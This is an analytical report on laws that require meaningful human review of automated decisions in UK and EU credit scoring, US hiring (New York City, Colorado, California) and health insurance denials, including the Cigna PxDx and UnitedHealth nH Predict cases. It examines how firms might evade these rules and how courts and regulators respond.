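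The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the company relied on profiling to reach the decision, so a bank employee's involvement is less likely to be meaningful if they merely follow a credit score. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. But the Act does not specify whether a score can itself be a decision, and British courts do not have to follow the SCHUFA judgment.

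The British rule could save money only for a bank that would otherwise have to review every refusal beforehand. If that bank reviews only on request, and 5% of refused applicants ask, its yearly review costs for 100,000 refusals fall from €1 million to €50,000. A bank in the EU that qualifies for the contract or consent exception can already review only on request, so it wouldn't gain this saving.

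Even that bank gains little by moving its software to London. The GDPR also covers companies outside the EU that offer services to people inside it, so an applicant in Munich keeps her rights wherever the bank makes its decision. A scoring supplier in London has a somewhat better argument that the GDPR doesn't cover it, because it sells to banks and offers no services to the applicant. A regulator would need another basis for applying the GDPR, such as the rule on companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU.

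A simpler option for a bank with customers in both Britain and the EU is to automate more of its British lending and leave its EU process unchanged. British applicants may lose human review, but the EU rule still covers the same decisions, so its leakage rate does not change.

There appears to be no documented case of a lender or credit agency moving decisions to Britain because of the reform. Campaigners have so far worried more about legislatures weakening rights than about companies moving decisions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break* warns of a race to the bottom in which the EU weakens rights because other jurisdictions do. The British Act and the Commission's proposal both move toward weaker rights, which is weak evidence that one prompted the other and no evidence that companies moved. If banks that lend in both markets began sending EU applicants' files to British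 affiliates after the reform, and genuine human review of those files became less common, the reform would be a likely cause.

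## Hiring laws in New York, Colorado and California

An employer that ranks job applicants with software can try to escape a human-review rule by saying that a recruiter made the decision and the software only helped. A recruiter usually takes part somewhere in the process, so the employer rarely needs a foreign affiliate to escape the rule. New York City, Colorado and California each test the employer's claim differently. If the claim succeeds, the applicant loses most of the law's protections, such as an audit of the software, notice that the employer used it, or a second review of her application by a person.

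### New York City's missing audits

Local Law 144, which New York City has enforced since July 2023, requires an employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to have an independent auditor test it for bias by race and sex each year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool in advance. The law does not require human review, but human involvement can affect whether it applies, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. Under the city's rules, a tool does so only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by a person. An employer that interviews its finalists and gives the interview more weight than the tool's score does not need an audit.

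An employer can avoid the law under the weighting test without changing how it hires. Suppose the software's score counts for 40% of the total and the interview for 60%. The law does not apply because the interview outweighs the score. If the employer instead listed the interview as two criteria, technical knowledge and communication, at 30% each, the score would be the heaviest criterion and the employer would need an audit.

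The software can also matter more than its stated weight suggests. Suppose the software's score counts for 40% and the interviewer's for 60%. The software gives one finalist 90 out of 100 and another 50, while the interviewer gives the first 70 and the second 80. The first finalist wins by 78 to 68, although the interviewer preferred the second. If interviewers give everyone similar marks, the software's scores determine the ranking whatever the weights.

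Lucas Wright and colleagues looked for audits and notices from 391 employers in *Null Compliance* (2024) and found 18 audits and 13 notices. The 373 employers without a published audit could include some that don't use such software, some that are exempt because their recruiters keep enough discretion, and some that are breaking the law. An applicant can't tell which from their websites. The compliance rate depends on how many of the 391 employers needed an audit, since 18 audits would mean 90% compliance if 20 needed one and 9% if 200 did.

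The city can't tell these employers apart without looking at internal records to find out how each one weighs the score against everything else. An applicant who finds no audit doesn't know whether she has grounds for a complaint. An employer that claims its recruiters decide therefore saves the cost of an audit, and nobody outside the company can tell whether skipping it was a violation.

### What Colorado's law requires

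Colorado has made the same claim harder to defend. In 2024 its legislature passed a law against algorithmic discrimination, but replaced it before it took effect. The official record of the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), shows that it went from introduction to signature in under two weeks in May 2026. The law firm Davis Polk describes the new law's duties on software developers as decidedly narrower than the old duty of reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 about jobs, homes, loans, education and several other services.

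Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* imposes duties on an employer when software "materially influences" its decision. The software's output must be more than a minor factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. It does not have to be the main factor, so giving the interview more weight than the score can let an employer escape New York's law but would not be enough in Colorado.

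An employer that uses such software must tell applicants so, and a prominent public notice is enough. If it rejects someone, it must explain within 30 days what part the software played. The applicant can then ask for "meaningful human review" by a person with authority to change the decision. The Act sets four requirements for the reviewer, who must:

- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available
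- have training for the review
- not default to the software's output
- have enough information to understand the output's purpose, limits, inputs and main factors

This comes close to defining genuine review, and the third requirement rules out rubber-stamping. But the list does not mention time, so a trained reviewer with full authority could still technically comply with only two minutes per file.

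The Act also grants this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase it does not define. Suppose an employer rejects 200,000 applicants a year and 5% of them ask for a review. At 30 minutes each, the 10,000 reviews would take 5,000 hours and cost $200,000 at $40 an hour. The employer could call that unreasonable, and if the attorney general agreed, the employers that automate the most would have the best excuse for not reviewing. The cost is only $1 per rejected applicant, however, which is a good reply to that claim. It is harder to solve the problem that someone else may have the job by the time the review ends. The Act provides for reconsideration, but an employer might decide that reconsidering an applicant for a filled job would serve no commercial purpose.

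The Act excludes software used solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. A program that shortens each application to half a page would be excluded, but one that sorts applications by quality would not, because it ranks people. Modern language models make this distinction harder to apply. A summary that mentions a candidate's two-year career break and omits her promotion could lead the employer to reject her, even without a score or a recommendation. If the summary calls her a "weak fit", it classifies her, and the employer probably loses the exclusion. A selective summary has much the same effect, but it is much harder to prove that the software did more than summarise.

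General-purpose chatbots have their own exclusion, provided that nobody markets, configures or intends them for consequential decisions and that their usage policy forbids such use. The exclusion seems not to apply when a recruiter pastes 200 CVs into a chatbot and asks for the best ten, because the recruiter intends to use it for a consequential decision. The employer may not know that the recruiter has done this.

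The Act covers work only where an employer-employee relationship exists or may result, and it also excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technologies. If Colorado treated Uber's drivers as independent contractors, automated suspensions like those in the Dutch case would probably fall outside the Act on both grounds.

### Moving the software or buying it from someone else

An employer gains little by running its software outside Colorado, because the Act protects employees, job applicants who live in Colorado, and "any individual" whose access to an opportunity in Colorado is being evaluated by a person doing business there.

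Law firms disagree about whether the Colorado Act covers people who live outside the state. Littler reads it as excluding applicants and employees who are not Colorado residents. Ogletree Deakins warns national employers that it covers out-of-state applicants for Colorado jobs. The words "any individual" support Ogletree Deakins's reading. Under Littler's reading, the third group would add little for job applicants, since the Act already lists Colorado residents. Until a court or the attorney general settles the point, an employer could follow Littler and not notify a Texan who applies for a job in Denver.

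An employer that buys its software must still give the notice, explain the rejection and arrange the review. The developer must supply instructions, known limitations and the information the employer reasonably needs for its explanations. These duties address the problem in the SCHUFA case more directly, where neither the bank nor the credit agency would explain the score. But the employer has to pass on details such as the data sources only to the extent that the developer provides them, and the developer can withhold trade secrets if it tells the employer it is doing so. The explanation an applicant receives may therefore contain little detail.

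She also cannot use the Act to correct opinions, predictions or scores, only factual errors in her personal data, such as a wrong employment date. If a score is unfair but contains no factual error, human review is her only remedy under the Act.

### How the presumption works

The Act lets the attorney general clarify "materially influence" with presumptions, examples and objective indicators. If the attorney general set a presumption that a score influenced a hiring decision, the law would treat that as true unless the employer disproved it, so the attorney general would not have to prove the influence.

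The Colorado Attorney General's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published in August, listed four things to consider when deciding whether an output was only a minor factor: whether the decision-maker looked at the output first, whether the decision matched it, whether the decision-maker saw the primary evidence, and whether their judgement was independent. The law firm Fisher Phillips concluded that most résumé-ranking software would fit the draft's presumption, and that a recruiter who hired from the top of a ranked list would trigger it.

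The attorney general asked the public to choose between two standards. Under the stricter one, according to Ogletree Deakins, an output would count as minor only if its effect was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". The October draft used the other standard, which would make the Act easier for companies to escape, according to Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog.

The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a recruiting newsletter, quotes the main passages. An output is "presumed to Materially Influence" a decision if it ranks, scores, classifies or recommends a person and the employer reviews it before or during the decision-making process. A recruiter who sees the score therefore triggers the presumption, even if the score made no difference.

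In the rules' hiring example, a manager reviews work samples, interviews each candidate and looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score while deciding, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. If the manager instead hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the presumption stands.

To rebut the presumption, the employer can show that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information other than the output, had the authority and the time reasonably necessary to do so, and knew the subject. It can also show that it made a decision that went against the output. According to a Fisher Phillips analysis that Staney cites, merely stating that a person made the final decision is not enough.

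Colorado's requirement goes further than the Amsterdam court did in the Uber case, where a single interview was enough. A Colorado employer would also have to show that its interviewer had enough time, authority and expertise. Because the employer knows in advance what evidence it will need, it can't easily blame an unclear standard for a lack of records.

An employer could avoid the presumption and make its hiring more independent by having the recruiter read the applications and write down a choice before opening the software's ranking. If the recruiter did not change the choice afterwards, the employer would not have reviewed the output before or during the decision. Since people tend to follow AI advice, this order protects applicants better than telling the recruiter to keep an open mind. But it loses most of the time that the software saves, so few employers are likely to adopt it for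 large applicant pools.

Evidence that recruiters overrule the AI is easier to manufacture. An employer could tell recruiters to choose the second-ranked candidate in every tenth search and then point to a 10% override rate. The attorney general should ask why the recruiter didn't follow the ranking. A note that the chosen candidate had repaired the same type of machine for six years is better evidence than an unexplained override.

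If the employer rebuts the presumption, the Act does not cover the software's role in that decision, so the rejected applicant gets no explanation and no right to a later review. This makes sense if a person has already considered her application properly. But the evidence listed for rebuttal concerns the decision-maker's time, authority, expertise and independent work, and does not include an understanding of the software's limits, which the later reviewer must have. The employer might therefore rebut the presumption even if its recruiter read every CV without knowing that the software marks applicants down for career breaks.

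If the presumption stands, the employer must answer a request for more information within 15 days, confirm a request for human review within 10 days and finish the review within 45 days. AI "may not assist" in that review, according to the passages Staney quotes. The ban stops an employer from having a second program check the first and calling that human review, but it also keeps the reviewer from using AI tools that might catch a mistake.

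### Objections from employers and consumer groups

Business groups argued that the presumption wrongly treats a decision that agrees with an AI output as one influenced by it. The October draft applied the presumption when the output concerned the applicant, the decision-maker had reviewed the output and the decision was consistent with it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected that the presumption would apply even if a trained reviewer reached the same conclusion independently. The SCHUFA test creates the same problem for a careful bank. Crenshaw added that employers would have less reason to pay for human review if it had no legal value.

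The first objection is partly right. Suppose a careful recruiter and the software agree on 85 of 100 applicants when the recruiter cannot see the scores, and on 95 when the recruiter can. Seeing the scores changed at least 10 decisions, but the recruiter would have agreed with the software on most of the others anyway. A presumption based on agreement covers all 95, so it is a sensible starting point only if rebutting it is cheap for an honest employer and being wrongly covered does little harm.

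Both conditions seem to hold for an employer that keeps notes. A recruiter who has read the applications and interviewed the finalists can record having done so in a few minutes. An employer that fails to rebut the presumption must give the applicant a notice, an explanation and perhaps a review, but the failure does not mean that it discriminated. If the applicant instead had to prove that the AI influenced the decision, she would be in as weak a position as Uber's dismissed drivers, who saw none of the review process.

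The adopted rules may partly answer the objection. In the passages Staney quotes, the presumption depends on whether the employer reviewed the output, and a decision that goes against the output counts as evidence for the employer. Agreeing with accurate software therefore does not by itself bring an employer under the Act. The human review that Crenshaw wanted to protect also remains useful, because it is the main way to rebut the presumption.

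Crenshaw also wanted the rules to exempt software that applies fixed criteria set by people. That is reasonable for a program that rejects applicants without a required nursing licence, since a person chose the criterion and anyone can check the result. It is much less reasonable for a program that rejects everyone whom a statistical model scores below 60, because the result still depends on the model's scores even though a person chose the cut-off. If every fixed cut-off were exempt, an employer could get any scoring software exempted by choosing a number. As a compromise, the October draft let employers cite consistently applied hard cut-offs as grounds for rebuttal.

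Crenshaw's argument about the later review is weaker. Crenshaw claims in the letter that the Act requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision, and that the draft rules required more. But the Act also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence and not to default to the software's output.

The October draft required employers to name their sources of personal data, including data brokers, and presumed that they knew which sources their vendors used. Crenshaw called this unworkable for employers with many suppliers and warned that disclosing final scores could help people reverse-engineer a model. The Chamber wanted at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations, and SIFMA (2026), a securities industry group, asked for enforcement to start in January 2028. The timing complaint is fair, since the attorney general adopted detailed rules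 six weeks before the Act takes effect. CCIA (2026), a technology industry group, objected to the threshold, noting that it was significantly lower than California's.

Consumer groups thought the October draft was too weak. The privacy group EPIC, which commented jointly with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, called it a positive step but said companies could use some provisions to evade responsibility. EPIC lawyer Kara Williams testified that "many of the draft rules will allow deployers to continue to avoid responsibility".

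Law firms' advice gives that worry some support. Proskauer tells employers to consider whether to make changes so that their AI tools do not "materially influence" decisions and the Act does not apply. The advice is lawful, and an employer could follow it in ways that serve the Act's purpose, such as giving up its ranking software or having recruiters assess every applicant properly. But an employer could also follow it by having recruiters tick a box that says "I considered other information". The advice shows that employers are thinking about the boundary before the Act takes effect, but not which of these changes they will make.

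### A law that nobody can enforce yet

Colorado's employers face little risk for now, because the attorney general cannot act on violations of the state's 2024 AI law. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the law, and the US government joined the case on xAI's side. On 27 April 2026 the court approved the parties' agreement to suspend enforcement. The law would otherwise have taken effect on 30 June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

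The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) also covers any law that replaced the 2024 law in the same legislative session, including SB 26-189. xAI must ask for a preliminary injunction within 28 days of the rules' final adoption. Until 14 days after the court rules on that request, any violation is safe from enforcement, and the attorney general may not open an investigation into it.

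If the adoption on 19 November counts as final, xAI has until 17 December 2026 to file. But Staney wrote on 3 December that the rules were not yet final, so the deadline may be later. The order bars enforcement based on when a violation occurs, so the attorney general cannot pursue a protected violation later. The date of the court's ruling is unknown, but if it were 1 March 2027, an employer could not face enforcement under the Act for a violation on or before 15 March, even if xAI lost.

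Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. The Act gives applicants no new right to sue, although they can still sue under existing discrimination laws. Until 2030, the attorney general must also give a company 60 days to fix a violation if a fix seems possible, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Even after the court's protection ends, an employer could therefore wait for a warning before keeping records of its reviews. It could not recreate the missing notes on past decisions, but whether it has "cured" the violation may depend on what the attorney general accepts.

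The Act's budget also suggests light enforcement. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the 2026–27 fiscal year and assumed the work would need another 0.4 of a full-time employee. With that little money and staff, most employers would probably never have to rebut the presumption.

### California's narrower test

California's rules on automated decisions, part of the state's consumer privacy regulations, also take effect on 1 January 2027. They cover only software that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, according to *A view from DC*, an opinion piece for the privacy association IAPP (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). Software does this when a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement.

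In California, a person's involvement counts only if they know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision. An employee who approves 200 rejections without reading them fails the second condition. This test is stricter than the word "involvement" suggests, and quite close to how European regulators interpret "solely" automated. California differs most from Colorado when a recruiter meets all three conditions but the score still influences the decision. California's rules then do not apply, while Colorado's do unless the employer can prove how the recruiter worked.

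California's rules also cover fewer employers than Colorado's. Zweifel-Keegan notes that they apply only to businesses that have at least about $28 million in annual revenue, handle the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing such information. Colorado's Act has no such minimum and covers nonprofits. A 15-person architecture firm that ranks applicants with software would normally escape California's rules but not Colorado's.

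Where California's rules do apply, a business must let people either opt out of the automated decision, which Colorado does not offer, or appeal to a person who can overturn it. But this requirement does not apply to hiring software that assesses only how well someone would do the job and works without unlawful discrimination. Most ranking software is marketed as doing this. A Californian applicant may therefore learn that software rejected her and still have no right to a human review.

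The regulations are privacy law. California's governor also signed a separate bill on automated systems in employment, SB 947, in September 2026.

### One ranking tool under all three laws

Suppose a company has offices in New York City, Denver and Los Angeles and is large enough for California's rules to apply. It advertises the same job in each city, and 200 people apply to each office. Its software scores every applicant from 0 to 100 and shows the recruiter only the top 20. The recruiter chooses one of them and signs off on the result.

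All three laws apply most clearly to the 180 applicants whom the recruiter never sees, however carefully the finalists are interviewed. In New York, the score was the only criterion for rejecting them. In Denver, it constrained the recruiter's choice and decided their outcome, which meets the Act's definition without any presumption. In Los Angeles, no person took part in their rejection. Employers that describe their hiring as human-led often mean the last stage, but most rejections happen at the first.

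For the 20 finalists, the result depends on what the recruiter does and what the company can prove.

| What the recruiter does | New York City | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks only at the ranking and picks the top name | Law applies | Law applies | Rules apply |
| Reads CVs, interviews, sees the scores and keeps notes | Exempt if another criterion has at least as much weight as the score | Presumption applies, but the company can probably rebut it | Exempt if the recruiter understands the score and can change the result |
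| Does the same work but keeps no notes | Exempt on the same condition | Law probably applies, because the company has little evidence | Exempt on the same condition, though hard to prove |

The company in the last row did nothing wrong in choosing its candidate. Colorado's Act still covers it, because an outsider can't distinguish it from a company whose recruiter invented the interviews. The presumption's real drawback is that it burdens honest companies like this one, though the company can avoid the problem next time by keeping notes.

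A presumption works best as a remedy for relabelling if a company would rather accept the law than pretend to fall outside it. In Denver, a company may save money by conceding that its software matters and accepting the Act. To take all 200 decisions outside the Act honestly, it would need a recruiter to assess every applicant. At 10 minutes each, that would take about 33 hours and cost $1,333 at $40 an hour. If it accepts the Act and 5% of the 199 rejected applicants ask for a review, it would have to do about 10 reviews, which would cost $200 at 30 minutes each. It would also have to send explanations, trace its data sources and handle corrections, but it could spread much of that work across many vacancies.

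Faking is even cheaper for the company, which could post no notice, tell applicants that its recruiters make all decisions, and prepare no evidence, in the hope that nobody asks. The presumption would quickly defeat this approach in an investigation, but a rejected applicant who doesn't know about the software has no reason to request one. As with a missing audit in New York, outsiders can't tell whether a missing notice in Denver means that the company uses no such software, could rebut the presumption, or is breaking the law.

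Colorado could reduce this ambiguity by requiring a notice whenever software scores or ranks an applicant, whatever the recruiter does afterwards. A company could still rebut the presumption and avoid the other duties, but it could no longer justify a missing notice by pointing to its recruiters' role. Anyone with a software vendor's customer list could start checking for notices. Applicants might ignore them, as many people ignore privacy policies. But this would add little burden for employers, since the Act already lets them give notice with a single public posting.

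## Doctors' signatures on automated insurance denials

American health insurers have been subject to human-review rules for longer than employers. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. An insurer can meet the wording of such a rule with a doctor's signature, so the rule's value depends on what the doctor does before signing. It also depends on who pays for the patient's plan, because federal law prevents state rules from applying to most workers who get health insurance through their jobs.

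### How an insurer decides a claim

An insurer may decide whether to pay before the patient receives care (prior authorisation) or afterwards, when the bill arrives. Software first checks that the plan covers the patient and the service, and that the diagnosis and procedure codes are valid. If a claim fails one of these checks, the insurer can usually reject it without involving a doctor.

An insurer can also refuse a covered service because it thinks this patient did not need it. Denials for lack of "medical necessity" are the ones state law typically reserves for doctors. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, describes the usual process. A nurse screens the claim, then a medical director, a doctor who works for the insurer, reviews the patient's records and the coverage policy and decides. Former executives said processing a denial this way can cost a few hundred dollars.

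An insurer could avoid the need for a doctor's signature by relabelling some medical denials. If a blood test doesn't match the diagnosis on the claim, the insurer could call the mismatch a coding error, which needs no doctor, or a sign that the patient didn't need the test, which requires a doctor to sign the denial. Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, treated such mismatches as medical denials, so it needed doctors to sign them.

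### How Cigna's doctors signed in batches

In March 2023, the news outlets ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna had made a list of the tests and procedures it would accept for particular illnesses. The software compared each claim with the list and sent mismatches to a medical director to deny. Former employees said these doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took about 10 seconds.

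Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year, which would have taken her about 40 hours at the average speed.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said PxDx existed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews happened after treatment, so nobody was refused care. Although the denials did not prevent treatment, they could leave patients with the bill. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, owed $350 for a vitamin D test that his own doctor had ordered because of bone pain. The test found a deficiency. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency,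 though he would have needed a test to document one. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test.

Batch signing also changed which claims Cigna denied. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who led the team behind PxDx, said that insurers used to pay many small claims because reviewing them cost more. In 2014 Cigna was paying every claim for a test of the autonomic nervous system without looking at the file. It estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would lead it to deny 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. A review costing a few hundred dollars would have wiped out that saving. The requirement for a doctor's review had protected patients with small bills by making their claims more expensive to deny than to pay, and batch signing removed that protection.

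Muney argues that everyone gains when insurers stop paying for unneeded care, and that may be true for many of the 17,800 claims. But Cigna made the saving by refusing claims without checking which patients had a good reason for the test, and it expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial.

### What time per case can prove

No doctor can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds. Cigna calls that figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) from one of the lawsuits over PxDx, and says its doctors checked the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information. It argues that they could work quickly because the policy already reflected the medical evidence.

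This argument is reasonable when two codes are enough to decide the claim. If a policy rules out a scan for a particular condition in every patient, reading the file adds little. The argument fails for a test like van Terheyden's, which was meant to find out whether he had the condition that would justify it. His bone pain was the relevant fact, and a doctor would have had to look for it.

An average review time can mislead in the insurer's favour or against it. If a doctor spends 0.2 seconds on each of 98 claims and 50 seconds on each of the other two, the average is about 1.2 seconds. Regulators should therefore ask for the time spent on each case and compare it with how long the relevant documents take to read.

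Longer reviews are not necessarily better, but some errors are found only when a reviewer takes the time to look. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director who found the wrong name, body part or disease in files that nurses had prepared. In one case, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day's correction prevented an almost certain denial. She said her bosses told her in 2020 to work faster or risk losing her job. If her account is right, a company can make a genuine review nominal by setting a speed target, without changing the doctor, the software or the written procedure.

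### Where the lawsuits stand

Six patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits but let three of them pursue a claim that Cigna had breached its duty to follow their plans' terms, which required a medical director to decide medical necessity. Cigna argued that it met this requirement because its doctors controlled PxDx. The judge replied that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" is not allowed under a plan that requires a doctor's decision (quoted in Hilton, 2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*).

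The other three patients could not challenge the use of PxDx because they could not show that it had handled their claims. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), a Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial came with a particular letter and that these patients had not received one. The patients had no evidence to the contrary. As with New York's missing audits, the people affected often cannot tell whether software decided their case.

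The case is still far from a verdict. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August by two remaining plaintiffs and Cigna, proposes giving the plaintiffs until 29 October to ask to represent a wider class of patients. Written arguments on that request would run until March 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

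UnitedHealth faces a lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. The patients have Medicare Advantage plans, private plans that provide benefits under Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, describes the lead case. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022, and UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

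UnitedHealth Group says in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that the nH Predict tool never denies care. About 2,000 care coordinators at its subsidiary naviHealth can approve a longer stay but cannot refuse one. They pass doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, who, the company says, decide without relying on the tool.

Even on this account, the software can affect the outcome, because coordinators use it to help choose when to review a stay. A patient whose case is reviewed on day 16 can lose coverage earlier than one whose case is reviewed on day 30. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, also cites internal documents in which naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days. For 100 patients with a total of 2,000 projected days, that leaves a margin of 20 days. Staff who face discipline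 for missing such a target have a strong reason to refer patients for denial around the date the tool projects, regardless of who signs the denial.

In its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Minnesota required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how these employees are paid, evaluated and disciplined, but not the tool's source code. The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. Because naviHealth's staff arrived at the same time as the software, the finding doesn't show how much of the increase came from either.

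Federal Medicare law overrode several of the patients' claims under state law. This left a contract claim, based on UnitedHealth's statement that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the patients must ask by 31 December 2026 to represent a wider class, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. The two sides are arguing over whether UnitedHealth may add a new defence against repaying part of the premiums, according to the *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026).

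Both cases now depend largely on promises the companies made in their own documents. An insurer that loses could hire more doctors, but it could also rewrite the promise, which it can't do with a state law. If the new wording said that "clinical staff, assisted by automated tools" make decisions, the next patient would have much less to sue over.

### California's SB 1120 and similar laws

California already allowed only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the relevant field, to deny care as medically unnecessary. Under SB 1120, in force since January 2025, an AI system, algorithm or other software tool may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. The professional must consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's medical history "as applicable", and the patient's individual circumstances.

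The software can still approve claims automatically, gather records and flag cases for a doctor. If an insurer uses it to help judge medical necessity, it must use the patient's own history and circumstances and cannot rely solely on data about a group. A forecast based only on how long similar patients stayed would not meet that requirement.

Four other states passed related laws in 2025, two of which took effect in 2026.

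| Law | Limit on medical denials | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | A licensed professional decides, and software may not deny, delay or modify care | January 2025 |
| Texas SB 815 | An automated system may not make the denial "wholly or partly" | September 2025 |
| Maryland HB 820 | Software may not deny, delay or modify care | October 2025 |
| Nebraska LB 77 | AI may not be the sole basis for the denial | January 2026 |
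| Arizona HB 2175 | A medical director reviews each denial individually and uses independent judgement | July 2026 |

Nebraska's "sole basis" is the easiest wording to escape, for the same reason that "solely" is easy to escape in the GDPR. Arizona's wording applies most clearly to Cigna's batches, because a doctor who submits 50 denials with one click has not reviewed any of them individually. Texas has the strictest wording, but the state will have to decide whether software has already "partly" made a denial when it flags a claim and sends it to a doctor's denial queue.

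In California, an insurer could argue that the words "as applicable" excuse a doctor from opening the patient's history when the codes seem to settle the matter. The insurer would still need a source for the patient's individual circumstances. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm", and it has said elsewhere that PxDx does not use AI. That might matter under a law limited to AI, but a program that matches codes against a list is surely a "software tool" under California's wider definition.

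None of the five laws sets a minimum time per case, and neither does the definition of meaningful human review in Colorado's Act. An insurer could therefore show a doctor one file at a time instead of a batch, for ten seconds each, and argue that the doctor had reviewed every one.

### The plans that state law cannot reach

Even a perfect state law would not protect most workers with employer coverage. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), the federal law on workplace benefits, overrides state laws that relate to employers' benefit plans. It makes an exception for state insurance law, so if an employer buys insurance, the policy must follow the state's rules. But a state may not treat an employer's own plan as an insurance company, so most state insurance rules do not apply to self-funded plans, in which the employer pays workers' medical claims from its own funds.

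Workers may not notice whether their employer buys insurance or self-funds, because many self-funding employers hire an insurer to run the plan. Two neighbours in Sacramento could both carry a Cigna card and have the same blood test, but SB 1120 would protect only the one whose employer bought insurance.

KFF, a health research organisation, found in its 2025 employer survey that 67% of covered workers were in self-funded plans, with about four in five at large firms and about a quarter at small ones. If a state matched the national average, its rule would miss 670 of every 1,000 workers with employer coverage because they would be in self-funded plans.

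That is an upper estimate of the gap, because KFF's survey includes state and local governments. ERISA does not cover their plans, so a state could still regulate them. If 100 of the 670 worked for such employers, ERISA would block the state's rule for 570. The share also varies between states and is probably lower in California, where Kaiser Permanente insures a large part of the workforce directly. The calculation excludes people who buy their own insurance, whom state rules do protect.

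None of this shows that employers self-fund to escape human-review rules. They do it to avoid state taxes on premiums, to offer one plan in many states, to avoid other state coverage requirements, and to keep the savings when claims are low. KFF found that 67% of covered workers were already in self-funded plans in 2020, years before SB 1120. Employers that had self-funded before the rule were not escaping it, and nobody appears to have documented an employer that switched because of it.

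Escaping the review rule could make self-funding more attractive to employers, but it would rarely be their reason for switching, because the extra savings would usually be small. Suppose an employer with 500 workers pays $6 million a year in premiums and its state taxes premiums at 2%. Self-funding would save it $120,000 in tax. If escaping the rule also let its plan refuse 100 more small claims at $135 each, it would save another $13,500. The savings would be larger for expensive care such as rehabilitation. Smaller firms can also self-fund, because they can buy stop-loss insurance to cover unusually high claims.

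Self-funding also changes who gains from a denial, because the employer keeps the money while the insurer that runs the plan earns fees. Emerson (2026), in *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth*, reports that six employers accuse UnitedHealth of improperly approving claims in their self-funded plans and charging undisclosed fees. An employer with that complaint might well want stricter claim screening, and software is the cheapest way to provide it.

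Workers in self-funded plans have some federal protection. If they appeal a denial that involved medical judgement, the plan must consult a health professional who took no part in the original decision. Most can then go to an outside reviewer, as van Terheyden did. But if workers appeal only 5% of denials, as Cigna expected for PxDx, the other 95% never reach that professional.

The same insurers run both insured and self-funded plans, so state rules could also affect plans they don't legally cover. If Cigna found it simpler to use one review process for everyone, SB 1120 would improve reviews in self-funded plans too, but the gap would remain if it kept two processes. Comparing review times in its insured and self-funded Californian plans would show which had happened.

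### What could make the signature mean something

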